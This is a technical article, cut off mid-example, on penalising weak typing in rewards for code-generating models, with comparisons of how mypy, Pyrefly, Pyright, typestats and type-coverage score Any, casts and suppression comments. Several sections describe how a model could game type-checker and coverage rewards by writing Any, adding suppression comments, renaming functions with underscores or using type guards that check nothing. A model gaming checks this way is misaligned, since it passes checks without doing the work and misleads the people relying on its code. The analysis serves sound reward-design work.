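# Type precision and type coverage as penalties in the rewards of code-generating models

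## Why passing a type checker says little about the types

A type checker is a program that reads source code without running it and reports operations that do not fit the types of the values involved. A type is, roughly, a set of values. For example, bool contains True and False, and str contains every text string. If a function expects a string and the program passes it a number, the checker reports an error at that line. Java and C++ build this check into the language, and a program with a type error normally will not run. Python checks each operation only when executing it. According to *Type system concepts* in the Python typing documentation, programmers can opt in to earlier checking by annotating variables, parameters and return values, which separate programs such as mypy then read. TypeScript adds similar checking to JavaScript.

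In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For code, software can compute the score without a human grader. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such rewards, ranks compiler and unit-test results as the most faithful signal for code generation wherever they are available, though this signal is often sparse. A type checker is a tempting addition because it needs no test cases and doesn't run the generated program.

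Any automatic reward can be gamed, meaning that a model can raise the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) used a compiler's output in the reward for models writing Java. They conceded that "many ridiculous programs compile" and warned that a model could learn to avoid errors by ending the program immediately. To counter this, they added a second model that tries to distinguish the generated program from a reference solution. In Python and TypeScript, a model can avoid errors less conspicuously by weakening the types and leaving the rest of the program intact.

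### One function, three ways

Gradual typing lets a program mix checked and unchecked parts. It uses a special type meaning "not known", called Any in Python and any in TypeScript. This type is compatible with every other type, so the checker accepts almost any operation on a value that has it. The function below trims the spaces around a string and puts the result in parentheses.

```python
from typing import Any

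def wrap_precise(text: str) -> str:
    return "(" + text.strip() + ")"

def wrap_any(text: Any) -> Any:
    return "(" + text.strip() + ")"

def wrap_ignored(text: object) -> str:
    return "(" + text.strip() + ")"  # type: ignore
```

Mypy accepts all three with its default settings. The last one uses `object`, the type of all Python values. Most values have no `strip` method, so mypy would normally report an error, but the comment at the end of the line silences it.

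Suppose the programmer types `split` instead of `strip`, an example from mypy's *Common issues and solutions*. The `split` method returns a list, and Python cannot add a list to a string. The precise version now fails the check. The other two still pass, and crash the first time anyone calls them with a string. Omitting the annotations hides the mistake just as well, because by default mypy does not check the body of a function that has none, so even `2 + 'a'` passes there.

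Any and the suppression comment are escape hatches, constructs that make a checker accept code it has not verified. The Python typing documentation's *Type checker directives* defines several others. With a cast, the programmer declares that a value has a given type; at runtime the cast returns the value unchanged, without checking it. The decorator @no_type_check, in checkers that support it, suppresses all errors in a function. A "type: ignore" comment alone on a line at the top of a file suppresses all errors in that file. TypeScript has type assertions, which serve the same purpose as casts. Rust has unsafe blocks, where the programmer may use operations that the compiler cannot check.

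A type checker can introduce vague types that nobody wrote. When TypeScript cannot infer the type of an unannotated parameter, it falls back to `any`, and the official page for the *noImplicitAny* option shows a call to a misspelt method, `subtr`, passing for that reason. Similarly, the *Typing FAQ* for Astral's Python checker, ty, says that ty reports no error for a missing annotation and uses a type called `Unknown`, which behaves like `Any`, when it cannot infer a type.

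### The precision order

Comparing versions of a function requires an order on types. Type A is at least as precise as type B, written A ⊑ B, if replacing zero or more occurrences of Any in B with other types gives A. So int ⊑ Any, and list[int] ⊑ list[Any] ⊑ Any. The order is partial because some types can't be compared, such as int and str, or tuple[int, Any] and tuple[Any, str]. The more precise type goes on the left, as in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing* (Siek, Vitousek and colleagues, 2015).

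The order extends to whole programs. P ⊑ Q means that P and Q contain the same code and every annotation in P is at least as precise as its counterpart in Q. For example, wrap_precise ⊑ wrap_any if we ignore their names.

A type can be precise without being narrow. The type `object` is as wide as possible because it covers every Python value, but it contains no `Any`, and the Python typing documentation classifies it as fully static. Changing `Any` to `object` therefore increases precision. It also makes checking stricter, because a checker allows nearly every operation on a value typed as `Any`, but only operations that all Python values support on one typed as `object`.

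The difference comes from how checkers compare two types. In the basic version of this test, two types are consistent if some type free of Any is at least as precise as both. Any is consistent with both int and str, but int is not consistent with str. A programmer can therefore assign 5 to a variable of type Any, then assign that variable to one of type str, and see no error at either step.

### The gradual guarantee and the reward

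Siek and colleagues proposed the gradual guarantee, a property that a gradually typed language should have. Its static half is that if P ⊑ Q and P passes the type checker, then Q passes too, with a type that is the same or less precise. So making annotations less precise never turns a well-typed program into an ill-typed one. The other half concerns what happens when the programs run.

The proof of the static half is short. Each check tests whether two types A and B are consistent, that is, whether some static type C is at least as precise as both. If A becomes vaguer, C is still at least as precise as both, so a check that passed before still passes. The same argument applies to every part of the program. *Gradual System F* (2018), which extends the guarantee to a language with generic functions, also states the converse reading, that making types more precise cannot repair a type error.

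Now let the reward be 1 if a program passes the checker and 0 if it fails. For any precise program P and a vaguer version Q of the same code, the guarantee gives

reward(Q) ≥ reward(P).

When the reward depends only on passing the type checker, a precisely typed program can never score higher than the same program with Any in every annotation, though it can tie. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and a model's precisely typed programs pass four times out of five. They would average 0.8, while the same programs annotated with Any would average 1. Training that reinforces above-average outputs would then push the model towards Any. The strength of that push depends on how often precise types fail and how often the model initially tries vague ones.

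Code with precise types can fail a type check for more than one reason. Siek and colleagues illustrate two of them with a function that computes greatest common divisors and should return three numbers. In one variant, the code wrongly returns a pair. The checker accepts this without annotations but reports an error when the correct return type is added. In another, the code is right but the annotation is wrong, which also produces an error. Code can also fail when both it and its annotations are right, because checkers have limits. The *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* describes a nine-line program with precise generic types that runs without trouble but that mypy, pyright, pyre, Pyrefly and ty all reject.

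Adding unit tests to the reward does not favor precise types over vague ones. Python ignores annotations when it runs ordinary code, so the precise and vague versions of a function give the same results on the same tests. Libraries that read annotations at runtime, such as pydantic, are an exception. If the code has a bug that both the tests and the precise types expose, the precise version fails the tests and the type checker, while the vague version fails only the tests.

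The inequality holds the code fixed, but a model given the checker's messages may go on to fix the code. This favours precise types, which would give the model more errors to learn from and perhaps lead to better test results later. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar loop for annotations, in which mypy's errors go back to the model in a repair prompt. But the loop stops as soon as mypy exits with code zero, and by that rule alone, annotations consisting entirely of Any would pass on the first attempt. The pipeline also runs mypy with an option that silently replaces any module it cannot find with Any, which is sensible for isolated snippets but makes the check even easier to pass.

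### Where real checkers depart from the theorem

Siek and colleagues proved the guarantee for a small formal language with functions, integers and truth values, but left open whether it would hold for a full language with generics and type inference. Even a formal calculus can easily fail to satisfy it. The conference version of the calculus in *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026) failed the static guarantee because its definition of precision lacked a condition. The Python typing documentation describes the guarantee as a useful guideline rather than a strict requirement.

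In TypeScript, replacing a precise type with a vaguer one can make a program fail type checking when a function has several alternative signatures. *The secret trap when using ANY in TypeScript* gives the example of a function that turns strings into numbers and numbers into strings. If the function is passed a variable of type `number`, the result is a string. If the same variable is declared as `any`, TypeScript uses the first signature that fits, which returns a number, and rejects the line that stores the result as a string.

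In mypy, replacing a precise type with Any can also reveal errors, because mypy doesn't check code it considers unreachable. If an attribute has type str and the program asserts that it is None, mypy infers that the assertion must fail and skips the lines after it, so it doesn't report any errors there. If the attribute has type Any instead, the assertion might succeed, so mypy checks those lines and reports their errors.

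Deleting an annotation can also cause an error that replacing it with Any would not. A variable declared as a Shape can hold a Circle and later a Triangle. Without the declaration, mypy infers Circle from the first assignment and rejects the second.

The number of errors TypeScript reports need not rise with each additional strict option. *TypeScript strictness is non-monotonic* (Wilson, 2025) describes an example found while tightening the settings of a codebase at work. With strictNullChecks on and noImplicitAny off, TypeScript infers that an empty array can never hold anything, and reports an error when the code adds a number to it. Turning on noImplicitAny as well removes the error. Wilson calls this a low-consequence curiosity, which seems fair.

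These cases are too narrow to justify a pass-or-fail reward. The Python typing documentation requires that a bare "type: ignore" comment always suppress all type errors, so a vague program that fails in one of these cases can usually pass with one added comment. The more important exceptions are mypy options that deliberately make vagueness an error. For instance, --disallow-any-explicit rejects Any in annotations, and --disallow-untyped-defs rejects functions with missing or incomplete annotations. Under such options, the vague version can fail where the precise one passes, so the inequality above no longer holds.

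### A penalty for weak typing

The loss from vague types is measurable. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues on 40 bugs from 10 Python projects. Three type checkers together detected 35% of the bugs in the original code and 72% after the researchers added types. Part of that benefit is lost when a reward doesn't depend on type precision.

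One remedy is to compute a typing score, which measures how strongly the code is typed, and subtract reward when the score is poor. A graded score can also distinguish programs that a pass-or-fail test treats the same. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which compares rewards on four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, similarly attributes the denser learning signal from Pylint, a Python code checker, to the diverse aspects of code quality it captures. No published training run appears to have included an Any count or a coverage ratio in its reward, so the idea remains a proposal for types.

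A penalty that simply counts uses of Any would penalize justified uses as much as careless ones. Nsofor and Greenman counted 28,478 occurrences of Any in 221 Python projects that use mypy. Some were careless, such as declaring Any as the return type of a function that always raises an exception, even though Python has a precise type for that case. Others worked around limits of the type system. In 6,831 signatures, Any stood for the values of a dictionary, often because different keys held values of different types, which the ordinary dictionary type cannot express.

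Existing tools offer four kinds of score. An Any count is the number of expressions or annotations whose type is or contains Any. A coverage ratio is the share of examined expressions, identifiers or annotation places that a tool counts as typed, which allows comparison between programs of different lengths. A strict mode turns on optional checks that report some weakly typed code as errors, which keeps the reward pass-or-fail but makes passing harder. Ordinary Rust code has no equivalent of Any to fall back on, so the corresponding measure is an unsafe count, which is the number of unsafe blocks or the amount of code inside them.

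## Python: counting Any expressions and annotated symbols

Python tools measure how strongly a program is typed in two main ways. Mypy can count the expressions whose type is Any. Pyrefly, Pyright and typestats look at the places where a programmer can write an annotation, mostly in function signatures, and count how many have one. The same edit can raise one score and lower the other, so the choice of measure would affect what a model learns.

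### How mypy counts Any expressions

With the option `--any-exprs-report`, mypy writes a text file showing how many expressions of type Any a codebase contains. Mypy first checks the program and assigns a type to each expression it examines. Its statistics code then sorts these types into three groups. A type is precise if it contains no Any, as with `int`, and imprecise if Any is only a part of it, as with `list[Any]`. The third group is Any itself.

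The walk covers names, attribute accesses, calls, indexing and operators. Declared types count too, so a function with one annotated parameter and an annotated return type adds two items before mypy reaches its body. Literals such as `5` and `"port"` add nothing. From these totals, mypy's report code computes

coverage = (precise + imprecise) / (precise + imprecise + Any).

The Any total includes one for each unanalysed line, meaning a line that mypy skips as unreachable.

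The three versions of the bracket function in the previous section each contain seven items: the parameter type, the return type, the name `text`, the attribute `text.strip`, the call and two additions. All seven are precise in `wrap_precise`, so coverage is 100%. In `wrap_any`, the parameter's Any spreads through the whole expression, and coverage is 0%. The version with the suppression comment, `wrap_ignored`, gets 3 of 7, or 43%. Mypy has no type for `text.strip` despite the comment, so it falls back to Any, which spreads to the call and both additions.

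The count can detect a suppression comment that a pass-or-fail check would miss, but only if the suppressed error leaves an `Any` behind. The line `port: int = "80"  # type: ignore` contains one counted item, the declared type `int`, so its coverage is 100% even though the value is a string.

### Blind spots in the count

Because imprecise types count as covered, changing a parameter from `Any` to `list[Any]` improves the score, even though the type of the elements is still unknown. An expression that reads an element, such as `items[0]`, has type `Any`, but a function that only passes the list on contains no such expression. Mypy counts references to functions as precise even if the function has `Any` parameters, on the grounds that such references rarely cause trouble.

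Unreachable code lowers mypy's coverage score. In one of mypy's test cases, a function takes a string, prints it and then runs `assert False`, which always fails. Five items count: the parameter type, the return type, the call to `print`, the name `print` and the name of the parameter. None is Any, so coverage is 100%. A second file adds another `print` after the assertion. Mypy skips that line and counts it as one Any, so 1 of 6 items is Any and coverage is 83.33%. An unanalysed line counts once however many expressions it contains. Penalising unchecked code seems reasonable, though it has little to do with how precise the annotations are.

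The report does not count anything in the body of a function with no annotations, which mypy's default check also skips. In mypy's test for this case, a file has one unannotated function containing two assignments, and the report records no Any of any kind. A file containing only such functions has no counted items and gets no row in the coverage table. If it is the only file, the report gives a total coverage of 100%.

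Partial annotation does add Anys. In another test file, a function has an unannotated parameter `x` and the return type `None`, and mypy records one Any for `x`. Adding a return type to an unannotated function can therefore lower a file's coverage. A model rewarded only for coverage could score higher by omitting all annotations than by writing half of them. To prevent this, the reward would need a second check for missing annotations, such as mypy's `--disallow-untyped-defs` option.

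An unannotated function becomes partly visible in the report when checked code calls it. Mypy treats the result of the call as Any, and anything computed from that result may be Any too. The call must be inside an annotated function or at the top level of the file, because mypy skips calls inside other unannotated functions. Even then, the effect can be small. For example, a program with no annotations might have `print(next_port(80))` as its only top-level statement, where `next_port` is one of its functions. The report counts two calls and two function names, and only the call to `next_port` has type Any, so the program's coverage is 75%.

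### How a cast scores

A cast such as `cast(int, data)` looks like an ordinary call. Mypy first scores the whole call by its resulting type, `int`, which is precise. It then replaces the call with its internal form of a cast and scores the expression inside, `data`, by its own type. It does not score the function name `cast` or the target type separately.

If `data` has type Any, the cast adds one precise item and one Any. The Any at the source stays in the count, but everything computed from the result now looks precise. Compare two ways of storing the value:

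```python
port: int = data
port: int = cast(int, data)
```

The first line has two items, the declared type and `data`, and its coverage is 50%. The second line adds the cast as a third item, and its coverage is 67%. The cast doesn't make the second line safer than the first, because mypy accepts an Any value for a variable of type `int` without a cast.

Counting Any expressions does not detect a cast when the original type is precise but wrong. If `name` is a string, both `name` and `cast(int, name)` have precise types, so neither adds to the count. To penalize such casts, a reward would have to count them separately.

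### Where an Any comes from

The same option produces a second file, which groups Anys by origin. Mypy lists seven origins, and one of its test files contains Anys from five of them.

| Origin | Typical cause | Count in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unannotated | A parameter without an annotation in a partly annotated function | 2 |
| Explicit | The programmer wrote `Any` | 4 |
| Unimported | A type from a module that mypy could not find | 2 |
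| Omitted generics | `List` without the type of its elements | 1 |
| Error | An expression containing a type error, such as a call to a missing method | 3 |
| Special form | Typing constructs that mypy represents internally as Any | 0 |
| Implementation artifact | A limitation of mypy itself | 0 |

This file also counts Anys nested inside larger types, such as the one in `list[Any]`, which the coverage formula ignores. If one Any results from another, mypy counts it under the original Any's category. The special forms column is always zero because mypy deliberately excludes these Anys. They come from constructs such as named tuple definitions, not from imprecise typing by the programmer.

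For a reward, the origins are arguably more useful than the percentage, because a model decides whether to write `Any` or omit an annotation, while an unimported type may only mean that the machine running the check lacks a package. Penalizing the model for a missing package would add noise. But origins don't separate careless uses from justified ones. A careless `Any` on a function that always returns a string would count as explicit, and so would most of the Anys that Nsofor and Greenman found in dictionary types, where the type system offered no easy alternative.

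### The line-precision report

Mypy's `--lineprecision-report` option classifies each line, rather than each expression, as precise, imprecise, Any, empty or unanalysed. A line with several expressions takes the category of the least precise one, so a line with ten precise expressions and one Any is an Any line. Blank lines, comments and docstrings are empty. Mypy prints the number of lines in each category and does not combine them into a score.

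This report does cover unannotated functions. In mypy's *check-reports.test*, a file of test cases for version 1.19.1, the two lines of

```python
def g():
    return 1
```

both count as Any, whereas the same function with an annotated return type has two precise lines. A parameter declared as a bare `list` makes its line imprecise. For this purpose the line report is better than the expression report, because leaving out annotations no longer hides the function.

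A line can also count as Any because of parameter types declared elsewhere. One test defines a function whose second parameter is optional and has type Any. A call that passes only the first argument is a precise line, but a call that passes both is an Any line, even if the second argument is the number 2. A model calling a badly typed library would therefore lose reward for annotations it did not write and may not be able to change. Layout also affects the result. Mypy counts an import spread over four lines as one line and treats the other three as empty, and a line's category doesn't depend on how much code the line contains.

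Mypy can export the same line categories in the Cobertura format, which many test-coverage tools read. This export counts every non-empty line that is not Any as covered, including unanalysed lines, which the expression report treats as Any. In mypy's test of the export, six of eight lines are covered, for a rate of 0.75, and one of the six contains a bare `Dict`. When a model adds dead code, coverage can therefore rise in the Cobertura report and fall in the expression report.

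### Counting annotation places

Pyrefly, a type checker from Meta, has a separate command for measuring coverage. Pyrefly counts function parameters, return types, module-level variables and class attributes. A place is typed if it has an annotation whose type contains no Any, any if it has an annotation whose type contains Any, and untyped if it has no annotation. This gives two percentages:

coverage = (typed + any) / all places

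strict coverage = typed / all places

Strict coverage is the natural candidate for a typing score, because ordinary coverage counts a signature containing only `Any` types as fully annotated. Unlike mypy's formula, strict coverage also rejects `list[Any]`. The command can return an error when either percentage falls below a threshold, or write a detailed JSON report.

typestats, a tool for measuring the public annotations of Python packages, uses a similar pair of ratios. The example in typestats' *Coverage metrics* has 12 annotation places, of which 10 have annotations. Three of the ten are Any. Coverage is 10/12, or 83%, and strict coverage is 7/12, or 58%. The two untyped places are class attributes, one assigned from a function call and the other inside the constructor.

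mypy and typestats handle types they cannot find differently. If a parameter has the type `ArrayLike` and the package defining it is missing, mypy treats the parameter as Any, while typestats counts it as typed whether or not it can resolve the name. The typestats score therefore doesn't depend on which packages are installed, which is convenient when scoring short generated programs. But an invented type name appears to count the same as a real one, so a type checker would still have to run alongside typestats.

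None of these tools examines function bodies in detail. The count excludes local variables because, according to Pyrefly's *What's type-coverage, and why should I care?*, users of a library never interact with them. The suppression comment in `wrap_ignored` does not affect coverage either. The function's signature contains no Any, so its strict coverage is 100%, compared with 43% by mypy's expression count. Pyrefly's JSON report lists suppression comments, so a reward could penalize them separately.

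Names that begin with an underscore are also excluded from the count. Python programmers use the underscore to mark a name as internal, and under Python's *Distributing type information*, type checkers follow this convention unless the module explicitly lists the name as public. Python's *Testing and Ensuring Type Annotation Quality* recommends adding an underscore to the start of internal names as one way to raise the score. This is good advice for a library, whose users should not depend on its internals. In a generated program, renaming a function to `_helper` would remove it from the score without improving its types.

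Stub files can also hide code from a coverage count. A stub is a separate file that contains only signatures, and when one exists, type checkers read it in place of the code. In an example from Pyrefly, three functions are fully annotated, but their stub omits one function and leaves a parameter of another unannotated. Coverage is therefore 3 of 5 places, or 60%, although an ordinary type check of the same files reports no errors. Conversely, a complete stub would give unannotated code full coverage.

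The tools also differ in how they count inferred types. For the module-level line `a = [3, 4, 5]`, mypy infers `list[int]` and counts the variable as precise. Pyrefly leaves the variable out of its count, because it normally counts an unannotated module-level variable only if the value comes from a function call, which hides the type from the reader. The Python typing documentation gives the same line as an example of an unknown type, since a library should annotate such a variable explicitly.

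### Pyright and whole symbols

Pyright, Microsoft's type checker, reports a type-completeness score through its `--verifytypes` option. The unit is a whole public symbol, such as a function or class, and a symbol counts only if every type in it is known. Pyrefly's *Bringing NumPy's type-completeness score to nearly 90%* illustrates this with two functions:

```python
def foo(a: int):
    return None

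def bar() -> int:
    return 1
```

`foo` lacks a return type, so one of the two symbols is complete and the score is 50%. Counting annotation places instead would give 2 of 3, or 67%.

The Python typing documentation's definition of type completeness treats a bare `list` as partially unknown but `list[Any]` as known, because the programmer has stated the element type. A completeness score based on this definition measures whether the programmer has specified each type, not how precise the type is. It cannot serve as a penalty for Any, because a model could satisfy it by writing Any everywhere.

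Unknown types also spread from one symbol to another. If a class has an unannotated attribute, the class is incomplete, and so is every function that returns it. This had a large effect in the numerical library NumPy. When developers at the software company Quansight Labs began work on its types in March 2025, Pyright gave it a completeness score of 18%. Excluding NumPy's tests and some unknown types from Python's standard library raised the score to 33%. The developers then noticed that 98% of the methods of NumPy's central array class had known types, but the class counted as incomplete because one method used a type name that did not exist. Correcting that name in a single line raised the score to over 80%, according to Pyrefly.

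The main classes in the data library pandas refer to each other, so one untyped attribute kept several of them incomplete. According to Pyrefly's *pandas' Public API Is Now Type-Complete!*, the library's type-completeness score started at 47%, stayed at around 60–70% while the work continued, and then rose suddenly to 100%.

Such jumps would make Pyright's score awkward to use as a reward. During the long plateau in pandas, better annotations barely raised the score, and in NumPy correcting one name raised it more than all the other work combined. Reinforcement learning works better when small improvements in the output produce small improvements in the reward. The problem would be milder for short programs, whose symbols have fewer connections, but a function with five of its six parameters annotated would still score the same as one with none annotated.

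Test code can also lower the score. In the Python forum thread *Call For Suggestions*, a contributor to NumPy's types found that the score was about 44% when it included the unit tests, which most users never see. The contributor noted that adding tests could look like a decline in typing, but also suspected that the score might be too high, because Pyright probably misses unannotated public modules written entirely in C.

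A complete set of annotations can still be wrong. NumPy did not run a type checker over its own code at the time of the Quansight project, so the score showed only that annotations existed, not that they matched the code. Mypy's expression count depends more on the code, because each expression gets its type from the operations around it, but mypy also accepts false casts.

### One module, two scores

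The following module reads a port number from JSON text and computes the next one.

```python
from json import loads

def read_port(text: str) -> int:
    config = loads(text)
    return config["port"]

def next_port(port):
    return port + 1
```

JSON text can contain many kinds of value, so the standard library declares that `loads` returns Any. Mypy accepts the module with its default settings.

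Pyrefly counts four places for annotations, two in each function. `read_port` has both annotations and `next_port` has neither, so strict coverage is 50%. Mypy counts eight items, all in `read_port`. The two declared types and the names `loads` and `text` are precise. The call, both occurrences of the variable `config`, and `config["port"]` are Any. So Mypy's coverage is also 50%, but this is a coincidence, as a few small edits show.

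| Edit to the original module | Annotation places (strict) | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Add only the return type `int` to `next_port` | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Add both annotations to `next_port` | 4 of 4 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Declare `config` as `dict[str, int]` | 2 of 4 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Rename `next_port` to `_next_port` | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

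Adding the return type improves Pyrefly's score, because there is one more annotation, but worsens mypy's, because mypy now includes `next_port` and counts the parameter, its use in the body and the sum as Any. A reward based on annotation places would therefore encourage this edit and one based on mypy's count would discourage it, although most programmers would call it a small improvement.

Declaring the type of `config` does not change Pyrefly's score, because `config` is a local variable. It nearly doubles mypy's score, because later uses of the variable become precise. But mypy does not verify the declaration. The value still comes from `loads`, so if the JSON text contains the port as the string `"8080"`, `read_port` returns a string, and passing it to `next_port` crashes the program. None of the edits in the table prevents this, because that would require checking the value at runtime.

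The two scores could be combined, for instance by requiring complete signatures and then penalizing Any expressions. This would remove the advantage of leaving functions unannotated and would also penalize Any inside function bodies, which counting annotated symbols misses. The combined score would still treat `config: dict[str, int]` as an improvement. Because both scores are ratios, a model might also raise them by padding the program with well-typed code.

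### Coverage reports at Dropbox

Companies used these measures to manage programmers' work long before anyone considered them for training. The best-documented case is Dropbox, where much of mypy's early development took place. Lehtosalo (2019), mypy's creator, describes the migration in *Our journey to type checking 4 million lines of Python*. Dropbox had about 420,000 lines of annotated Python at the end of 2016. The annotated code in its largest repository grew to almost 4 million lines in about three years.

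Each week, Dropbox emailed its teams a report on their annotation coverage, with suggestions for what to annotate next. Mypy's reports also identified sources of imprecision, such as explicit Anys and imports from libraries without annotations. Teams couldn't fix some of these themselves, so Dropbox contributed better type definitions for popular open-source libraries and added features to the type system, such as TypedDict, which gives each key of a dictionary its own type and so removes a common reason for using Any.

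Early in the migration, mypy checked only a small part of the code. Anything imported from outside that part had type Any, which Lehtosalo calls a major loss of precision. Adding a file to the check often exposed problems elsewhere, because values that had been Any now had specific types. Sometimes an Any had hidden an incompatibility between two separately annotated parts of the codebase, and programmers had to change many annotations in both.

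Dropbox also tried to generate annotations automatically. One tool recorded types while tests ran, but few people adopted it, partly because the results needed a lot of manual correction. Code owners wrote most annotations by hand. Dropbox at first only recommended annotations in files that already had some, then gradually tightened its rules until it required them in all new files and most existing ones.

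The growth in annotated lines does not show how much the coverage reports contributed, because Dropbox also made mypy faster, surveyed its users, gave talks and improved editor support during the same period. Lehtosalo concludes that there was no simple winning strategy. Unlike a model in training, the programmers had to maintain the code afterwards, so they had reason to write useful annotations. The reports also ranked modules and functions by how valuable it would be to annotate them, so a library module used in hundreds of places came before an old service that Dropbox was about to replace. A plain coverage ratio gives an annotation the same weight in either.

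## TypeScript: the type-coverage counter and how often coding agents write any

The TypeScript compiler, like mypy, works out a type for each name and expression in a program. The command-line tool type-coverage uses these types to measure how much of the code has type `any`. DepScope's *type-coverage*, a page of package statistics, puts its downloads at about 150,000 a week. The tool's README, *type-coverage*, defines the score as

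coverage = identifiers whose type is not any / all identifiers.

An identifier is a name in the code, such as the name of a variable, function or property. The README suggests using the score to track a project's migration from JavaScript to TypeScript, or to fail an automatic check when coverage drops below a threshold.

### Scoring a parsed JSON value

Suppose a program receives a user's details as JSON text and prints the name in capitals.

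```ts
interface User { name: string }

const data: any = JSON.parse(text);
console.log(data.name.toUpperCase());
```

If the text is `{"name": 42}`, the program crashes, because numbers have no `toUpperCase` method. TypeScript reports no error, because `data` has type `any`. The last two lines contain nine identifiers. Four of them, `name`, `toUpperCase` and both occurrences of `data`, have type `any`, so the coverage of these lines is 5 of 9, or 56%.

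Changing the declaration to `const data: User = JSON.parse(text)` raises the coverage to 100%, but the program still crashes on the same input. TypeScript's standard library declares that `JSON.parse` returns `any`, and the compiler accepts an `any` value where the code expects a `User`. The call still has type `any`, but it doesn't affect the score because the score counts only identifiers. Mypy's expression count would include the call, as would the coverage measure in Flow, another type checker for JavaScript, which counts expressions whose inferred type is `any`.

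The table compares seven ways of storing the parsed value. "Covered" means the tool counts the line as fully typed. The tool's strict mode adds rules and is separate from the compiler flag of the same name.

| Line of code | Default | Strict mode | Reading `name` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `const data: any = JSON.parse(text)` | Uncovered | Uncovered | Allowed without a check |
| `const data: any[] = [JSON.parse(text)]` | Covered | Uncovered since v1.7 | Allowed without a check |
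| `const data: {} = JSON.parse(text)` | Covered | Uncovered since v2.21 | Type error |
| `const data = JSON.parse(text) as User` | Covered | Uncovered in v2.8, probably covered since v2.9 | Allowed without a check |
| `const data: any = JSON.parse(text) // type-coverage:ignore-line` | Covered | Covered | Allowed without a check |
| `const data: User = JSON.parse(text)` | Covered | Covered | Allowed without a check |
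| `const data: unknown = JSON.parse(text)` | Covered | Covered | Type error until the program checks the value |

### The rules of strict mode

By default, the tool counts an identifier as uncovered only when its whole type is `any`. The checks for less obvious forms of `any` all require the `--strict` option. These checks may change few scores in practice. *源码解读之TypeScript类型覆盖检测工具type-coverage*, a Chinese walkthrough of the source code, gives an example project where the default mode counts 669 of 689 identifiers as covered and strict mode counts 667.

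The first loophole that type-coverage closed was `any[]`, TypeScript's counterpart of Python's `list[Any]`. Since version 1.7, the tool's strict mode has treated a type as `any` if one of its type arguments is `any`, as in `any[]` or `Promise<any>`. The changelog reproduced in Yarn's *type-coverage* dates this rule to January 2019. Four days later, version 1.8 extended the check to nested type arguments.

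The search looks inside type arguments but not inside properties or unions, according to the code in Socket's *type-coverage-core*, a comparison of two releases. A variable `data` of type `{ name: any }` therefore counts as covered, and so does a variable of type `any[] | null`, which holds either a list or null. The gap matters less for properties, because when the program reads `data.name`, the identifier `name` has type `any` and counts as uncovered.

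In June 2020, version 2.8 made strict mode also count type assertions as uncovered. Programmers write these as `data as User` or `<User>data`, and use `data!` to assert that a value is not null or undefined. Like Python's casts, assertions check nothing at runtime but improve the default score. The new rule exempts `as const`, which makes an inferred type narrower, and `as unknown`, which discards type information.

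Version 2.9 followed four weeks later and exempted safe assertions, such as asserting that a `Circle` is a `Shape`. The tool uses the compiler to check whether the original type is assignable to the asserted one. This works well for ordinary types but badly for `any`, which is assignable to almost every type. `JSON.parse(text) as User` therefore appears to pass as safe, unless the tool makes an exception for values of type `any`. Every type is also assignable to `any`, so the exemption covered `as any` too until, according to Socket, a later release removed it.

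The exemption probably rewards the riskier of two habits. If a programmer stores the parsed value as `unknown` and then writes `data as User`, strict mode counts the assertion as unsafe, because `unknown` is not assignable to `User`. If the value has type `any`, strict mode probably doesn't count the same assertion, even though the two programs behave identically.

Version 2.21, from February 2022, added `Object` and the empty type `{}` to the types that strict mode treats as `any`. The type `{}` accepts every value except null and undefined. Like Python's `object`, it is wide but fully static, so replacing `any` with it is an improvement. Strict mode doesn't count this improvement, but it does count `unknown`, which is even wider, as covered. In a reward, this inconsistency would matter little, since a model could write `unknown` instead.

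The tool has had its own suppression comments since version 1.9. The source code passes each `any` on a commented line to the function that records typed identifiers, so these identifiers count as covered and stay in the calculation. Each comment applies to a single line, and later uses of `data` still count as `any` unless they have their own comments.

Version 2.28, released in April 2024, reports comments meant to hide an `any` on lines that contain none. In strict mode, each of these comments now lowers the score because the tool adds it to the total as an uncovered item, as the code on Socket shows. This helps programmers remove comments they no longer need. But a comment that hides a real `any` raises the score even in strict mode, so a reward would have to count these comments separately or delete them before scoring.

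### What the rules leave open

No rule in either mode applies to `const data: User = JSON.parse(text)`. A model that learned to avoid assertions could use this form everywhere and reach 100% without checking any input. Biome's lint rule documentation, *noUnsafeTypeAssertion (JavaScript)*, lists annotations among the safer alternatives to assertions. That is good advice when the value has a known type, because the compiler compares that type with the annotation, but an `any` value gives it no type to compare.

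Since version 2.8.3, the tool counts an identifier as `any` only if both its own type and the type that the surrounding code expects are `any`. The changelog describes this as a way to avoid false positives. As a result, an `any` variable passed to a function that expects a `User` counts as covered, even though the unchecked value enters typed code there.

A program that checks the value at runtime also scores 100%:

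```ts
const data: unknown = JSON.parse(text);
if (typeof data === "object" && data !== null
    && "name" in data && typeof data.name === "string") {
  console.log(data.name.toUpperCase());
}
```

This version prints nothing when the name is 42, and doesn't crash. The compiler infers from the conditions that `data.name` is a string inside the block. But the code is longer than the single annotation and earns the same coverage, so the score doesn't favor it. Unit tests would favor it if they included malformed input.

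Programmers often move such conditions into a separate function, known as a type guard. This creates another loophole:

```ts
function isUser(value: unknown): value is User {
  return true;
}
```

A type guard with the return type `value is User` makes the compiler treat the value as a `User` whenever the function returns true, but the compiler doesn't verify that the function checks this. skills.sh's *Ban Type Assertions*, a set of instructions for coding agents, warns that replacing an assertion with an unverified type guard only moves the assertion. The type-coverage counter gives full coverage even to a guard that checks nothing.

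The README also warns that minor releases may tighten strict mode and so lower the score of unchanged code. Anyone using the tool in training would need to pin its version to keep rewards comparable across runs.

### The recipe for catch blocks

When a TypeScript program throws an error, a catch block receives the thrown value in a variable. This variable traditionally has type `any`, and the README describes catch blocks as the largest obstacle to 100% coverage. It offers two remedies. The option `--ignore-catch` leaves catch variables out of the count. The other remedy is to write every catch block like this:

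```ts
try {
  await ...
} catch (anyErr) {
  const err = <Error> anyErr
}
```

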